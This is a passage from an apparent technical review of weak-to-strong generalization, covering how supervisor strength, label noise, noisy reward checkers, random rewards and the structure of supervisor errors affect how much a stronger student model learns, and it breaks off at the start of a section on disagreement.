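Liu and Alahi avoided this problem by using AlexNet as the only supervisor and retraining its final layer for different numbers of steps. The student was a vision transformer pretrained with DINO, a method that learns from images without labels. The student's ceiling on ImageNet was 74%.

PGR was substantial under the strongest version of AlexNet and fell steadily as the supervisor got weaker. Students of weaker versions started from a lower accuracy, so they had a larger gap to close, and they closed a smaller share of it. Every version of the supervisor used the same features, so this is the cleanest evidence that PGR can depend on supervisor strength itself.

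The sweep probably didn't include a supervisor nearly as strong as the student. AlexNet scored 56.6% in Burns and colleagues' version of this experiment, and retraining its last layer is unlikely to raise that by much, so even the best version was probably more than 15 points below the ceiling. The weaker versions were undertrained, so fully trained small models with the same accuracies might produce a different curve.

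### Why students of much weaker supervisors improve and then get worse

The amount of training also affects these comparisons. Burns and colleagues tracked the accuracy of reward-modelling students during a single pass over the training data. Students typically improved throughout when their supervisors were close to them in strength, but those with much weaker supervisors often improved at first and then started to decline well before the end of the pass. The same happened on language tasks.

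The decline probably happens because the student first improves at the task, which it partly learned in pretraining, and then starts to learn patterns in the supervisor's errors. Those patterns help it predict the next weak label but make its answers less accurate. Models also commonly get worse when they memorize examples they train on repeatedly, but that can't explain this decline because the student trained on each example only once.

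Stopping training when the student was most accurate would have raised PGR by about 5 percentage points on reward modelling and 15 on language tasks. Finding that point requires correct labels, which are unavailable in a real case of weak supervision. Stopping when the student best matched held-out weak labels recovered only about 5 of the 15 points. The gains from stopping at the best point may also be slightly overstated, because the highest of many noisy measurements tends to be too high. A loss that reinforces the student's own predictions reduced the decline on language tasks.

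The student's advantage can also shrink as the number of weak labels grows. Zeinalpour and Najafi cite a large study of language models by Busbridge and colleagues (2025), in which adding more supervisor-labelled examples eventually eliminated this advantage, even when the student was much more capable.

If every student in a comparison of supervisors trains for the same number of steps, those with the weakest supervisors are the most likely to have trained past their peak accuracy. Part of the fall in PGR at large gaps between supervisor and student may therefore come from training too long. Researchers could check this by reporting each student's best accuracy during training next to its final accuracy.

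### Power laws linking supervisor and student error

Theorists have derived exact relationships between supervisor and student error for simple neural networks. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*, Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025) studied two-layer networks whose first layer is random and fixed, so each of its units computes a random feature of the input. Training adjusts only how the second layer combines these features. The supervisor has few units and the student has infinitely many.

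The analysis rests on several assumptions:

- The task is regression, and error is the average squared difference from the true value.
- The supervisor has learned from unlimited correct data, so it makes mistakes only because it has too few units.
- The student starts from zero and has unlimited weak labels.
- Training stops at the right time. If it continued indefinitely, the student would reproduce the supervisor exactly.

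Under these conditions, the student's error can fall as a power of the supervisor's error:

student error ≈ constant × (supervisor error)^p

Halving the supervisor's error halves the student's error if the exponent is 1, and cuts it to a quarter if the exponent is 2. Medvedev and colleagues proved an exponent of 2 for a simple linear network. For networks with ReLU units, a standard nonlinear type, they proved that the exponent is at least about 1.49. That proof assumes Gaussian universality, meaning that replacing the network's features with Gaussian random variables leaves the errors essentially unchanged. In simulations with supervisors of 16 to 256 units, the best-fitting exponent was 1.85.

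Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, raised the ReLU exponent to 2 for targets with a single level of complexity. They also relied on Gaussian universality. Both teams showed that no exponent above 2 is possible in this setting. If error is scaled so that a model that always predicts zero has an error of 1, the student's error in Oliveira and Paquette's formulas can't be lower than the square of the supervisor's. Since an infinitely wide student has a ceiling error of zero, this sets the following limits:

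| Supervisor error | Lowest possible student error | Largest possible reduction | Highest possible PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 |

The highest possible PGR rises steadily as the supervisor improves, while the largest possible reduction in error peaks halfway and is small at both ends. The rise in PGR resembles the chess results, where PGR was near zero under the weakest supervisors and much higher under stronger ones. It fits the results for Qwen3-8B on AIME poorly, since a supervisor that scored 4.3% was almost as useful there as one that scored 18.9%. The networks in the theory have no information about the task before training, but Qwen3-8B could already solve nearly a fifth of the problems. The limit is also specific to this model of regression. In classification, labels barely better than chance can work well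 if their errors are random.

The theory also suggests why students decline sooner under weaker supervisors. Oliveira and Paquette divide the student's error into bias and variance. Bias, which here is mostly the part of the target that the student has not yet learned, falls during training. Variance, the part of the error that depends on which random features the supervisor has, rises as the student copies more of the supervisor's mistakes.

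The student learns simple patterns first and complex ones later. It does best if training stops after it has learned the target but before it reaches patterns so complex that the supervisor gets them wrong. A larger supervisor can handle more complex patterns, so there is a longer period in which training can safely stop. If the same happens in language models, students whose supervisors are nearly as strong as they are could improve throughout a pass over the data because the pass ends before their accuracy starts to fall.

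A target that combines simple and complex patterns is harder to learn from a weak supervisor. Oliveira and Paquette analyse a target with a strong simple pattern and a faint complex one. If the supervisor is too small to learn the complex pattern, the student can't learn it from the supervisor's labels either. The student's error is then lower than the supervisor's by at most a constant factor, even with the best choice of when to stop training.

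A larger supervisor can learn both patterns, but by the time the student has learned the faint one, it has started to copy the supervisor's errors on the strong one. The best exponent relating the student's error to the supervisor's falls from 2 to 5/3. Leaving constants aside, a supervisor error of 0.01 would lead to a student error of about 0.0005, compared with 0.0001 at an exponent of 2.

Other recent theory also finds that students can remove their supervisors' variance. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) finds that the student's error can fall faster than the supervisor's as models and datasets grow. This is always possible if most of the supervisor's error is variance. In *What Makes a Strong Model?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) find that the student in linear regression filters out noise left over from the supervisor's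 training. Differences in how much of their error is variance may therefore partly explain why equally accurate supervisors produce different students.

### Where the results agree and why tasks differ

Where supervisors differed widely in accuracy, the stronger ones produced better students on science questions, grade-school maths and image recognition. The AIME experiment is the main exception, probably because its students came within two points of the accuracy reached by training on correct labels, whichever supervisor they had. PGR is less consistent. It rose with supervisor strength on Burns and colleagues' language tasks, on chess and on ImageNet, but it stayed level in Lang and colleagues' SciQ experiment and fell on AIME. The student's gain over its supervisor has to shrink as the supervisor approaches the ceiling, but it can also be small under very weak supervisors, as it was on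 chess.

Burns and colleagues did not settle why reward modelling went so much worse than the language tasks. The result may partly depend on how well the student represents the task before it sees any weak labels. An extra round of finetuning on chatbot conversations, combined with stopping training at the best point, raised PGR from about 10% to 30–40%. Many of their language and chess results were similar, so the original training method caused much of the difference.

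The format of the labels may also have contributed to the difference between chess and language. The labels on language tasks were probabilities, whereas each chess label was a single move, which didn't show how uncertain the supervisor was. The task and the format changed together, so these experiments don't show how much of the difference comes from the format.

The supervisor's errors also matter, even when the task stays the same. On five sets of multiple-choice questions, Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained two students of similar size on labels from much smaller models of their own families. Qwen3-14B improved from 79.4% to 86.0%, close to the 87.0% it reached with correct labels. OLMo2-13B improved only from 73.8% to 74.7%, well short of the 81.2% it reached with correct labels. Its supervisor was less accurate, at 43.1% compared with 52.6% for Qwen3-14B's. When the researchers kept only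 the labels that a separate network rated as reliable, OLMo2-13B reached 80.9%, which shows that the unreliable labels had held it back.

Li and Cai used simulations to measure how much the structure of a supervisor's errors can weaken the link between its accuracy and its usefulness. The rank correlation between accuracy and usefulness was 0.70 when the errors had no particular structure, but 0.34 when they were structured so that the student would copy some and filter out others. If real tasks differ as much in the structure of their errors, the relationship between supervisor and student accuracy will be clear on some tasks, while on others researchers will need many more supervisors to detect it.

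## Learning from labels barely better than chance

A supervisor that guesses at random teaches a student nothing about which answers are correct. In principle, though, labels that are right only 51% of the time can produce an almost perfect student, provided that there are enough labels and their errors are random. In chess, students of the smallest supervisors barely outperformed those supervisors.

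### Why gains might vanish near chance

If a supervisor's labels on a yes/no task have no connection to the correct answers, a student trained on a billion of those labels still couldn't tell the correct rule from its opposite.

Labels slightly better than this contain very little information. If both answers are equally common, a label that is correct with probability p provides 1 − H(p) bits of information about the correct answer, where

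H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A correct label provides 1 bit of information, a label from a supervisor with 60% accuracy provides 0.029 bits, and a label from one with 51% accuracy provides 0.00029 bits. About 3,500 labels from the 51% supervisor provide as much information as one correct label. If every supervisor labels the same number of examples, the amount a student can learn from the labels must fall to zero as supervisor accuracy approaches 50%.

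In random feature networks like those Medvedev and colleagues studied, a supervisor with an error of 0.99 can't produce a student with an error below about 0.98, even with unlimited labels, where 1 is the error of always predicting zero. The supervisor has too few features to learn most of the target, and its errors follow a fixed pattern, so more labels don't average them out.

### How random errors average out

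There is reason for optimism when the supervisor's errors have no pattern. Suppose the examples fall into groups whose members share a correct answer, the student can already tell which examples belong together, and the supervisor errs independently on each example. The student can then take a majority vote of the supervisor's labels within each group.

Write γ for the supervisor's edge over chance, so that its accuracy is 50% + γ. Among n labels, the number of correct ones exceeds half by γn on average, and random variation in that number is about √n/2. The excess grows faster than the variation, so a large enough vote is almost always right. The number of labels needed is approximately

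n ≈ z²(1/4 − γ²)/γ²

where z is 1.645 for a vote that is right 95% of the time. This gives about 65 labels for a 60% supervisor and about 6,800 for a 51% supervisor. For small edges, the number grows as 1/γ², so an edge one tenth the size requires about 100 times as many labels.

The accuracy of the vote depends on both the edge and the number of labels:

| Labels per group | 51% supervisor | 55% supervisor | 60% supervisor |
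|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 53% | 63% | 75% |
| 101 | 58% | 84% | 98% |
| 1,001 | 74% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 10,001 | 98% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The gain under the 51% supervisor grows from 2 points with 11 labels per group to 47 points with 10,001. The gain does not disappear below some minimum edge over chance, but it could easily appear to in a study that gives each supervisor the same modest number of labels.

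Real examples rarely come in interchangeable groups, so a student has to learn a rule that covers many different examples. The same arithmetic applies if the student is choosing among rules it can already represent. Suppose one rule is always right and another is right half the time. They disagree on half the examples, and on those, the labels from a 51% accurate supervisor match the correct rule 51% of the time. The student needs about 6,800 disagreements, or 13,500 labels in total, to choose the correct rule with 95% reliability. If it has to exclude a million wrong rules that are each right half the time, about 140,000 labels are enough, only ten times as many.

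The more a pretrained student's prior knowledge narrows the set of plausible rules, the fewer labels it needs to choose among them. A student that only memorizes each label can't average out the errors.

### Why boosting is different

Boosting also combines predictors slightly better than chance into an accurate one, but it needs correctly labelled examples and several weak predictors, rather than a single weak supervisor. It trains a weak predictor on the examples, gives more weight to those the predictor got wrong, trains a new predictor on the reweighted data, and repeats. The final prediction is a weighted vote of all the predictors.

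If each predictor has an edge of at least γ on its own weighting of the data, the vote's error on the training examples after T rounds is at most e^(−2γ²T). Guaranteeing an error below 5% takes about 150 rounds with an edge of 10 percentage points and 15,000 with an edge of 1 point. The number of predictors needed therefore scales with 1/γ², as the number of labels did earlier.

A fixed supervisor can't supply the different predictors that boosting needs. Suppose it is right on 60% of the examples. AdaBoost, the best-known boosting method, increases the weight of the other 40% until they make up half of the total weight. The supervisor's weighted accuracy is then 50%, so reusing its predictions adds nothing. Boosting also needs the correct labels to find the errors, and a student in weak-to-strong training doesn't have them.

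### What changes when the errors have a pattern

A trained model usually makes similar mistakes on similar inputs. Suppose a supervisor is right about every example in 51% of the groups and wrong about every example in the other 49%. Its accuracy is still 51%, but the labels within each group now all agree, so a majority vote can't correct the wrong ones. The student scores 51% however many labels it gets.

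Much weaker patterns in the errors also limit the benefit of extra labels. If errors within a group have a correlation of just 0.01, unlimited labels are only as useful as about 100 independent ones. Under a 51% supervisor, the vote's accuracy then levels off at roughly 58%. The 1/γ² rule is therefore a best case for real supervisors. When errors are not independent, whether a student can do well depends on how its features differ from the supervisor's.

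### A near-random supervisor with an almost perfect student

In *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, Wu and Sahai (2025) found conditions under which the supervisor's accuracy approaches 50% while the student's approaches 100%. They excluded independent label noise as too easy. Their student can represent the supervisor exactly, so it could copy every error.

As usual, the supervisor trains on correct labels and the student trains only on the supervisor's labels. The supervisor has n training examples and the student has n^x, where x is greater than 1.

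Both models are linear classifiers with more features than training examples, so many choices of coefficients fit the training labels perfectly. Training selects the one with the smallest sum of squares. This solution relies more on features that vary a lot, because they can fit the labels with smaller coefficients.

The features are Gaussian random variables, and a small "favoured" group varies more than the rest. The correct answer is the sign of one favoured feature. The supervisor has a subset of the student's features, including the one that determines the answer, but its favoured features stand out less from the rest than the student's do.

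The student has n^p features, of which n^r are favoured. Each favoured feature has about n^(p−k) times the variance of an ordinary one, so a larger k means that the favoured features stand out less. With p′ and k′ for the supervisor's values, its accuracy approaches 50% as n grows if 2k′ > p′ + 1. The student's accuracy then depends on the number of weak labels:

- It approaches 100% if x > k′ − min(1 − r, p + 1 − 2k).
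- It approaches 50% if x is below that boundary.

The theorem also requires k > x, k′ > 1 and x < (p + 1 + k − k′)/2. The last condition caps the number of weak labels. Wu and Sahai added it for technical reasons but believe it is close to necessary.

For example, with n = 10,000, p = 2, r = 0.5, k = 1.6, p′ = 1.3 and k′ = 1.2, a favoured feature has about 40 times the variance of an ordinary one for the student, but only 2.5 times for the supervisor. The boundary is x = 1.4, or about 400,000 weak labels, and the theorem applies up to about 2.5 million. These numbers are only rough, because they ignore constant factors and the switch is sharp only in the limit of very large n.

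With correct labels, the same student would need about 63,000 examples, so it would also end up close to guessing if it trained directly on the supervisor's 10,000 correct training labels. In this example, the student does better if a nearly useless supervisor trains on those labels and then labels much more data for it.

The supervisor's accuracy in this example always stays above 50%. Its edge over chance shrinks in proportion to n^−0.1, so n has to grow about a thousandfold to halve it. The theorem covers edges that approach zero, but a student would still learn nothing from a supervisor with no edge.

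### Why the student can recover the signal

On a new example, the student's score is effectively a multiple λ of the feature that determines the correct answer, plus independent noise of a standard size. Its accuracy is then

1/2 + arctan(λ)/π

which is 50% for λ = 0, 75% for λ = 1 and about 97% for λ = 10. Wu and Sahai calculate λ as the amount of the true signal that survives both stages of training, divided by the contamination from everything else.

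The supervisor's rule contains a little of the true feature and tiny amounts of a huge number of irrelevant ones. The irrelevant features cause repeatable errors, but no single one accounts for many of them. The true feature's contribution is concentrated, and it stands out more among the student's features than among the supervisor's. More labels therefore strengthen the true feature's influence on the student faster than that of the irrelevant features.

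The most important assumption is that the student has better features than the supervisor. If they had the same features, the student could not go from guessing to near-perfect accuracy with any number of labels within the theorem's range. Zeinalpour and Najafi found that a student can improve on a supervisor with identical features, but the two results are compatible because they studied reductions in squared error, which can be much smaller than a jump from guessing to near-perfect accuracy.

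The student also has to give little weight to the features behind the supervisor's errors. Wu and Sahai expect that a student whose features partly emphasize those errors would copy them given enough labels. They expect the same in their original model once labels far outnumber the student's features.

The jump to perfect accuracy depends on the correct answer aligning with a single favoured feature. This would rarely happen in practice, and Wu and Sahai expect a transition between two intermediate error rates instead. In their simulations with n = 50, the student's accuracy rose gradually as the number of weak labels increased.

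They extended the result to tasks where an example can belong to several classes. Their analysis suggests that weak labels in this format can sometimes work where the same number of correct single-class labels fail, because when there are many classes, each single-class label is a positive example for only one of them. How much a strong model can learn from a near-chance supervisor therefore also depends on the format of the labels.

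### Reinforcement learning with a noisy checker

In reinforcement learning, the weak supervisor may be a checker that marks the student's own answers. Its true-positive rate is the fraction of correct answers it accepts, and its false-positive rate is the fraction of wrong answers it accepts. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that the difference between them determines the direction of learning:

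J = true-positive rate − false-positive rate

One analysis covers GRPO, which reinforces the attempts at each problem that score above that problem's average. J is the rate at which the checker rewards correct attempts minus the rate at which it rewards wrong ones, so correct attempts are rewarded more often only if J is positive. If the checker rejects correct attempts and accepts wrong ones at the same rate, J is twice the amount by which its accuracy exceeds 50%.

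Write b for the probability that the model gives a wrong answer. In the simplest version of their analysis, it changes during training at the rate

db/dt = −η(J/σ)b²(1 − b)²

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Errors become rarer if J is positive and more common if J is negative. If J is zero, there is no trend in either direction. There is also no learning when b = 1, because a model that never produces a correct answer gives the checker nothing to reinforce.

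Rad and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems. They checked each answer with unit tests and flipped some of the results at random. The model made eight attempts per problem, and training lasted 1,410 steps. Averaged over five runs, accuracy on 594 held-out problems was as follows:

| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Final accuracy | Change (points) |
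|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% | −12.6 |

The results match the predicted change of direction at J = 0. The collapse at J = −0.1 is surprisingly severe for a checker that is only slightly misleading. Part of the cause may be that the software gave no reward to answers over the length limit. As answers got longer, this would have added false negatives and pushed J further below zero.

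These results also show why accuracy is a poor measure of a checker. The model initially solved about 12.8% of problems, so the checker with a 70% false-positive rate judged only 39% of its answers correctly, while the checker with a 70% false-negative rate judged 91% correctly. Both checkers had a J of 0.3 and improved the model. A checker that rejected everything would have been 87% accurate at the start, but its J would have been zero.

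Of the two checkers with J = 0.3, the one with no false positives worked better than the one with no false negatives. Rad and colleagues connect this difference to their formulas for late training, but those formulas predict faster progress with the checker that had no false negatives. Their equation for the whole of training fits better. At the starting accuracy, it predicts learning about 2.3 times as fast with the checker that had no false positives, because that checker's rewards vary less. But it also predicts about the same initial speed for that checker and the one with J = 0.7, even though the J = 0.7 checker did much better.

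### Whether noisy rewards only slow learning

Rad and colleagues predict that training with any positive J eventually reaches the same accuracy as training with perfect rewards, and that noise only slows learning. Their experiments ended too early to test this. The prediction also fails if training penalizes the model for moving away from its original behaviour, as is common. The model then settles at an intermediate accuracy that depends on J.

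The analysis describes the average update, but individual updates vary randomly around it. When J is small, the useful movement grows as J times the number of steps, while the random movement grows as the square root of the number of steps. The useful movement therefore outgrows the random movement only after a number of steps proportional to 1/J², the same relationship as in the majority vote.

Other experiments show that the effect of random errors varies greatly between models. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of imperfect checkers. In one study, Qwen2.5-7B improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on the maths benchmark MATH-500 with the rewards flipped on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% without flips. Flipping the rewards on half the questions prevented learning, as expected at J = 0. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% flipped, even though J was still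 0.4.

Non-random errors can do more lasting damage. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) compares GRPO with five improved algorithms on data with wrong labels, and none of the five was more robust. On AIME competition problems, models trained on the noisy data started to get worse after about 400 steps, while the model trained on clean data kept improving. Gupta and Joshi attribute the difference from more optimistic studies to the type of error, since these wrong labels followed the model's own mistakes.

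### Improvement from random rewards

The J rule predicts no systematic improvement from random rewards, but some models improve substantially. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards unrelated to its answers. Its MATH-500 score rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. The same training often failed to improve Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models.

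Shao and colleagues attribute the improvement to clipping, which limits how much one update can change each token's probability. The limit is proportional to the token's current probability. If it is 20%, one update can raise a token from 2% to at most 2.4%, but it can raise a token from 90% to 100% without reaching the limit. Random updates can therefore strengthen patterns that are already common in a model's answers. Qwen2.5-Math often writes computer code while solving maths problems, and the share of its answers containing code rose from 65% to over 90%.

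Later work disputes this explanation. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports that the bias from clipping is too small to explain the gains, and that some other model families improve too. It suggests instead that the gains arise because a more accurate model produces fewer wrong answers for random rewards to reinforce.

Alternatively, the model may have already seen the test. According to Gupta and Joshi, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeats the experiment on newly generated arithmetic problems. Correct rewards produced steady improvement, random rewards produced at most small and unstable gains, and inverted rewards quickly destroyed performance.

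*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found that as contaminated Qwen models trained on uninformative rewards, they became worse at predicting the text of the questions but better at predicting the answers. One would expect this if training made memorized answers easier to retrieve.

But contamination can't be the whole explanation. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used synthetic arithmetic problems and versions of OLMo-2-7B saved at different points in pretraining. Early in pretraining, neither correct nor random rewards helped much. By the end of the main pretraining phase, correct rewards raised accuracy by an average of 79.5 points and random rewards by 4.3. Shortly into the next phase, which used more carefully selected data, random rewards raised accuracy by an average of 26.8 points, from 13.5%.

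The eight runs behind that average varied widely, and four of them reached 59–78% and produced most of the gain. Across 12 versions from this later phase, the average effect of random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points for only three versions. Random rewards can bring out a student's knowledge, but not reliably, and someone without correct answers could not pick out the successful runs.

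Mao and colleagues also trained an earlier and a later version of the model on the same answers with the same random rewards. With one set of answers, the later version gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one 2.9. With another set, the later version gained 4.5 points and the earlier one 0.6. Both versions had the same training data, so these differences must come from what each had already learned.

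The input also matters. When Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, the best run improved from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they removed the instruction too, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The instruction contains no answers, but it prompts the model to reason through a maths problem, and training can reinforce that behaviour.

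Changing the prompt can sometimes raise a model's score without any training. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up to their random-reward experiments, Shao and colleagues report that an irrelevant prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4% over its score with the default prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several reinforcement learning papers with official or standardized evaluations and found discrepancies. They argue that a trained model should at least outperform the original model when the original is given a few examples in its prompt. Otherwise, much of the apparent benefit of random rewards could come from a starting score that was too low.

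Random labels should work less well in naive finetuning. If each label is a coin flip, the loss is lowest when the student assigns a 50% probability to each answer, so training gradually erases what it had learned about the task. Finetuning on worked solutions is different because the solutions also demonstrate a format and a way of reasoning. Mao and colleagues found that later versions of OLMo-2 benefited most from solutions with the numbers masked, much as they did from random rewards.

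### Limited data and the flat chess result

Prior knowledge also affects how much data a student needs. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, trained models by reinforcement learning on as few as eight maths problems with correct rewards. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained 29.7 points on MATH-500 before its training reward levelled off at around step 300. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gained 10.8 points before its reward levelled off after 55 steps. Llama models needed at least 512 problems to improve substantially.

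Eight problems can't teach a model much mathematics, so Qwen's improvement must have come mainly from what it already knew. Rahman and colleagues tested this by giving a Llama model more pretraining on maths and then finetuning it on detailed reasoning. The model could then learn from scarce data and noisy rewards in settings where it had previously failed. Their experiments don't test near-chance supervision directly, but they show that the number of labels needed from a given supervisor depends on the student model.

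This makes the chess result hard to interpret. The smallest supervisors may have been too close to chance for the amount of data available, their errors may have been easy to copy, or the students may have known too little about chess. Burns and colleagues found that students were more accurate when trained through a chain of models than when trained directly on the weak labels. In the chain, the same weak supervisor labelled data for a slightly larger model, which labelled data for a larger one, and so on.

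The original chess labels therefore contained useful information that direct training did not use. The same was true of language tasks, where a loss that reinforced the student's own predictions raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and the largest student. So a low gain under naive finetuning is weak evidence that the supervisor's edge over chance was too small to be useful.

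### What has to vanish for the gain to vanish

When the supervisor is near chance, the student's gain over it disappears only if the student also ends up near chance. For that to happen, the student must learn nothing new from the labels and must either lack prior knowledge of the task or lose it during training. A student that already did well before training keeps a large gain as long as training does no harm.

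A stricter measure is the improvement that comes from the content of the labels. This improvement vanishes when the supervisor's edge over chance is zero, whatever the student already knows, because the labels then carry no information about which answers are correct. With a small positive edge, it also vanishes if there are too few labels or if the student copies the supervisor's errors. Prior knowledge can reduce the number of labels the student needs.

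The untrained student's accuracy is an imperfect measure of its prior knowledge. Mao and colleagues found two versions of OLMo-2 that both scored 3.5% before training, but when trained with the same correct rewards, one peaked at 8.5% and the other at 55%. Experiments with near-chance supervisors therefore need both an untrained baseline and a control in which the same student trains on coin-flip labels or rewards. If the supervisor's labels work better than the coin flips, its slight advantage over chance is helping the student. If they don't, repeating the comparison with more labels can show whether a lack of data was the reason.

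## Random and systematic label errors, and which ones a student copies

A student tends to copy its supervisor's errors when they follow a pattern it can learn, and to average out the rest. Which errors are copied depends on the student, because a pattern that one model learns easily can be effectively noise for another.

### Three meanings of "systematic"

People call a supervisor's errors systematic for different reasons:

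- An error is repeatable if the supervisor makes it again after retraining with a different random seed or different examples.
- An error is predictable if some rule, however complicated, says from the input when it will occur.
- An error is learnable if the student in question can represent that rule and picks it up from the weak labels.

Label errors that persist when the weak supervisor is retrained are often ones a student can learn. For example, a small model with no feature for negation will keep misreading negated questions however often researchers retrain it. The presence of a negation predicts these errors, and a larger model can easily learn that pattern.

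But an error can be predictable even if it would not recur after the supervisor is retrained. Suppose the longer answers in a supervisor's small training set happened to be the correct ones most of the time, so the supervisor learned to favour long answers. Retraining it on other examples would remove this bias, but the student only sees labels from one version of the supervisor, and the bias is consistent across those labels.

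An error can also be fully determined by the input without being learnable by the student. Suppose each example has three independent features, each equally likely to be +1 or −1, and the correct value is the first feature. The supervisor always answers with the first feature plus the product of the other two, so its average squared error is 1. The student predicts a weighted sum of the three features. Because the product is uncorrelated with each feature, the best-fitting weights are 1, 0 and 0, which give the correct value exactly. With n weak labels, the student's average squared error is about 3/n, the same as if the supervisor's errors were independent noise of the same size. A student with a fourth feature equal to the product would copy the error in full.

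Whether a student copies a supervisor's error depends only on whether the student can learn it. An error the student can't learn is random for that student, even if the supervisor makes it every time.

### How squared error divides into copied and filtered parts

The division is exact for a student that can produce any weighted sum of its features, has unlimited weak labels and minimizes squared error. If f is the correct values and e is the supervisor's error, the weak labels are f + e. Training projects these labels onto the student's features, meaning that it finds the weighted sum closest to them.

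The supervisor's error has two parts. The student's features can reproduce one part, e_in, and the other, e_out, is uncorrelated with everything the student can produce. If ‖e‖² stands for the average square of e, Li and Cai show that

supervisor error = ‖e_in‖² + ‖e_out‖²

student error = A + ‖e_in‖²

reduction in error = ‖e_out‖² − A

A is the error the student would still have after training on correct labels, because its features may not be able to reproduce the correct values exactly. The student copies all of e_in and none of e_out, so it outperforms its supervisor only if e_out is larger than A.

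If A is zero, PGR calculated from squared errors is

PGR = ‖e_out‖² / (‖e_in‖² + ‖e_out‖²)

If a student copies every supervisor error it can learn and no others, its PGR is the share of the supervisor's error that it can't learn. The size of the error cancels out, so a supervisor with an error of 10 and one with an error of 1 give the same PGR if the same share of each error is learnable. PGR can therefore change with supervisor strength only if that share changes too.

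Li and Cai's example of two sets of supervisors with equal average error follows from these formulas. The supervisors' error is 5, made up of a component of size 4 and a component of size 1, and A is 2. If the student can represent only the smaller component, its error is 2 + 1 = 3 and PGR is 0.67. If it can represent only the larger one, its error is 2 + 4 = 6 and PGR is −0.33. A student trained on correct labels would beat the supervisors in both cases, so being the stronger model isn't enough to ensure that a student trained on the supervisors' labels beats them.

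The division is less clear when training also shrinks the student's predictions towards zero, as many forms of regularization do. Li and Cai give the example of a student that halves every label. If the correct value is 1, a correct label leads the student to predict 0.5, while an incorrect label of 2 leads it to predict 1, because part of the supervisor's error cancels the student's own.

### Which errors real models can represent

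Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, apply similar reasoning to the internal features of pretrained models. They study each model's principal representations, roughly the main directions in which its features vary. In their analysis, the supervisor's errors hold the student back only in directions that the student's principal representations cover and the supervisor's do not.

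The damage comes from what the supervisor can't represent, because its error includes any part of the correct answer it can't express. If the answer depends partly on negation and the supervisor has no feature for negation, its labels won't reflect that part. A student with a negation feature could have learned to use it from correct labels, but in the weak labels, negation makes no difference. Uzunoğlu and colleagues list missing information separately from copied mistakes when they summarize why students fall short of the ceiling, but in the projection formulas both belong to e_in.

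Xue and colleagues derived a measure from the overlap between these directions that needs no correct labels for the task. Across eight datasets, with 150 small transformers and 52 large language models, it correlated strongly with student performance. This is some of the best evidence that the linear theory applies at least partly to real models, although a correlation with overall performance doesn't show which individual errors the students copied.

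They also found that a student can fit wrong labels during training without repeating the errors elsewhere, if it fits them using minor features specific to each training example. A student's accuracy on the weak labels it trained on is therefore a poor guide to how many errors it has copied, which has to be measured on new examples.

### When disagreement with the supervisor measures the gain

Nobody can calculate e_out without knowing the correct answers, but it is easy to measure how much a trained student disagrees with its supervisor. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a link between the two. If disagreement is the average squared difference between the two models' predictions, then

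student error ≤ supervisor error − disagreement

The student therefore improves on its supervisor by at least as much as it disagrees with it. The proof relies on four conditions:

- The measure of error is squared error.
- The functions the student can learn form a convex set, so that any weighted average of two of them is also one it can learn. This holds if finetuning adjusts only a final linear layer.
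- One of these functions is exactly correct.
- Training finds the function that fits the supervisor best over the whole distribution of inputs, as if there were unlimited weak labels.

The proof applies a version of Pythagoras' theorem to three points: the supervisor, the student and the correct function. The student is the closest point to the supervisor within the convex set, and the correct function is also in the set, so the angle at the student must be at least 90 degrees. The squared distance from the supervisor to the correct function is therefore at least the sum of the other two squared distances. For the projecting student described above, the angle is exactly 90 degrees if A is zero, and the gain and the disagreement then both equal ‖e_out‖².

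Charikar and colleagues also considered students that can only approximate the correct function. If the smallest error the student can reach is ε, the guarantee weakens by an amount of order √ε. With only n weak labels, it weakens further by an amount of order n^(−1/4). Reducing this last term to a tenth takes 10,000 times as many labels.

In their experiments, the gain was close to the disagreement on synthetic regression tasks and on predicting the properties of molecules. For the molecules, they kept the student fixed and used small transformers of eight widths as supervisors. They then tested whether supervisor error minus disagreement, which is the theorem's upper limit on student error, could identify the supervisor with the best student. It did so on two of three datasets. On the third, choosing a supervisor this way led to a student with an error of 5.0, while the best student's error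 was 3.8.

On two of the datasets, the supposed upper limit was sometimes negative, which is impossible for a squared error, so the conditions can't have held exactly. The method also requires knowing the supervisor's error, and measuring that takes some correct labels.

### Why disagreement can mislead

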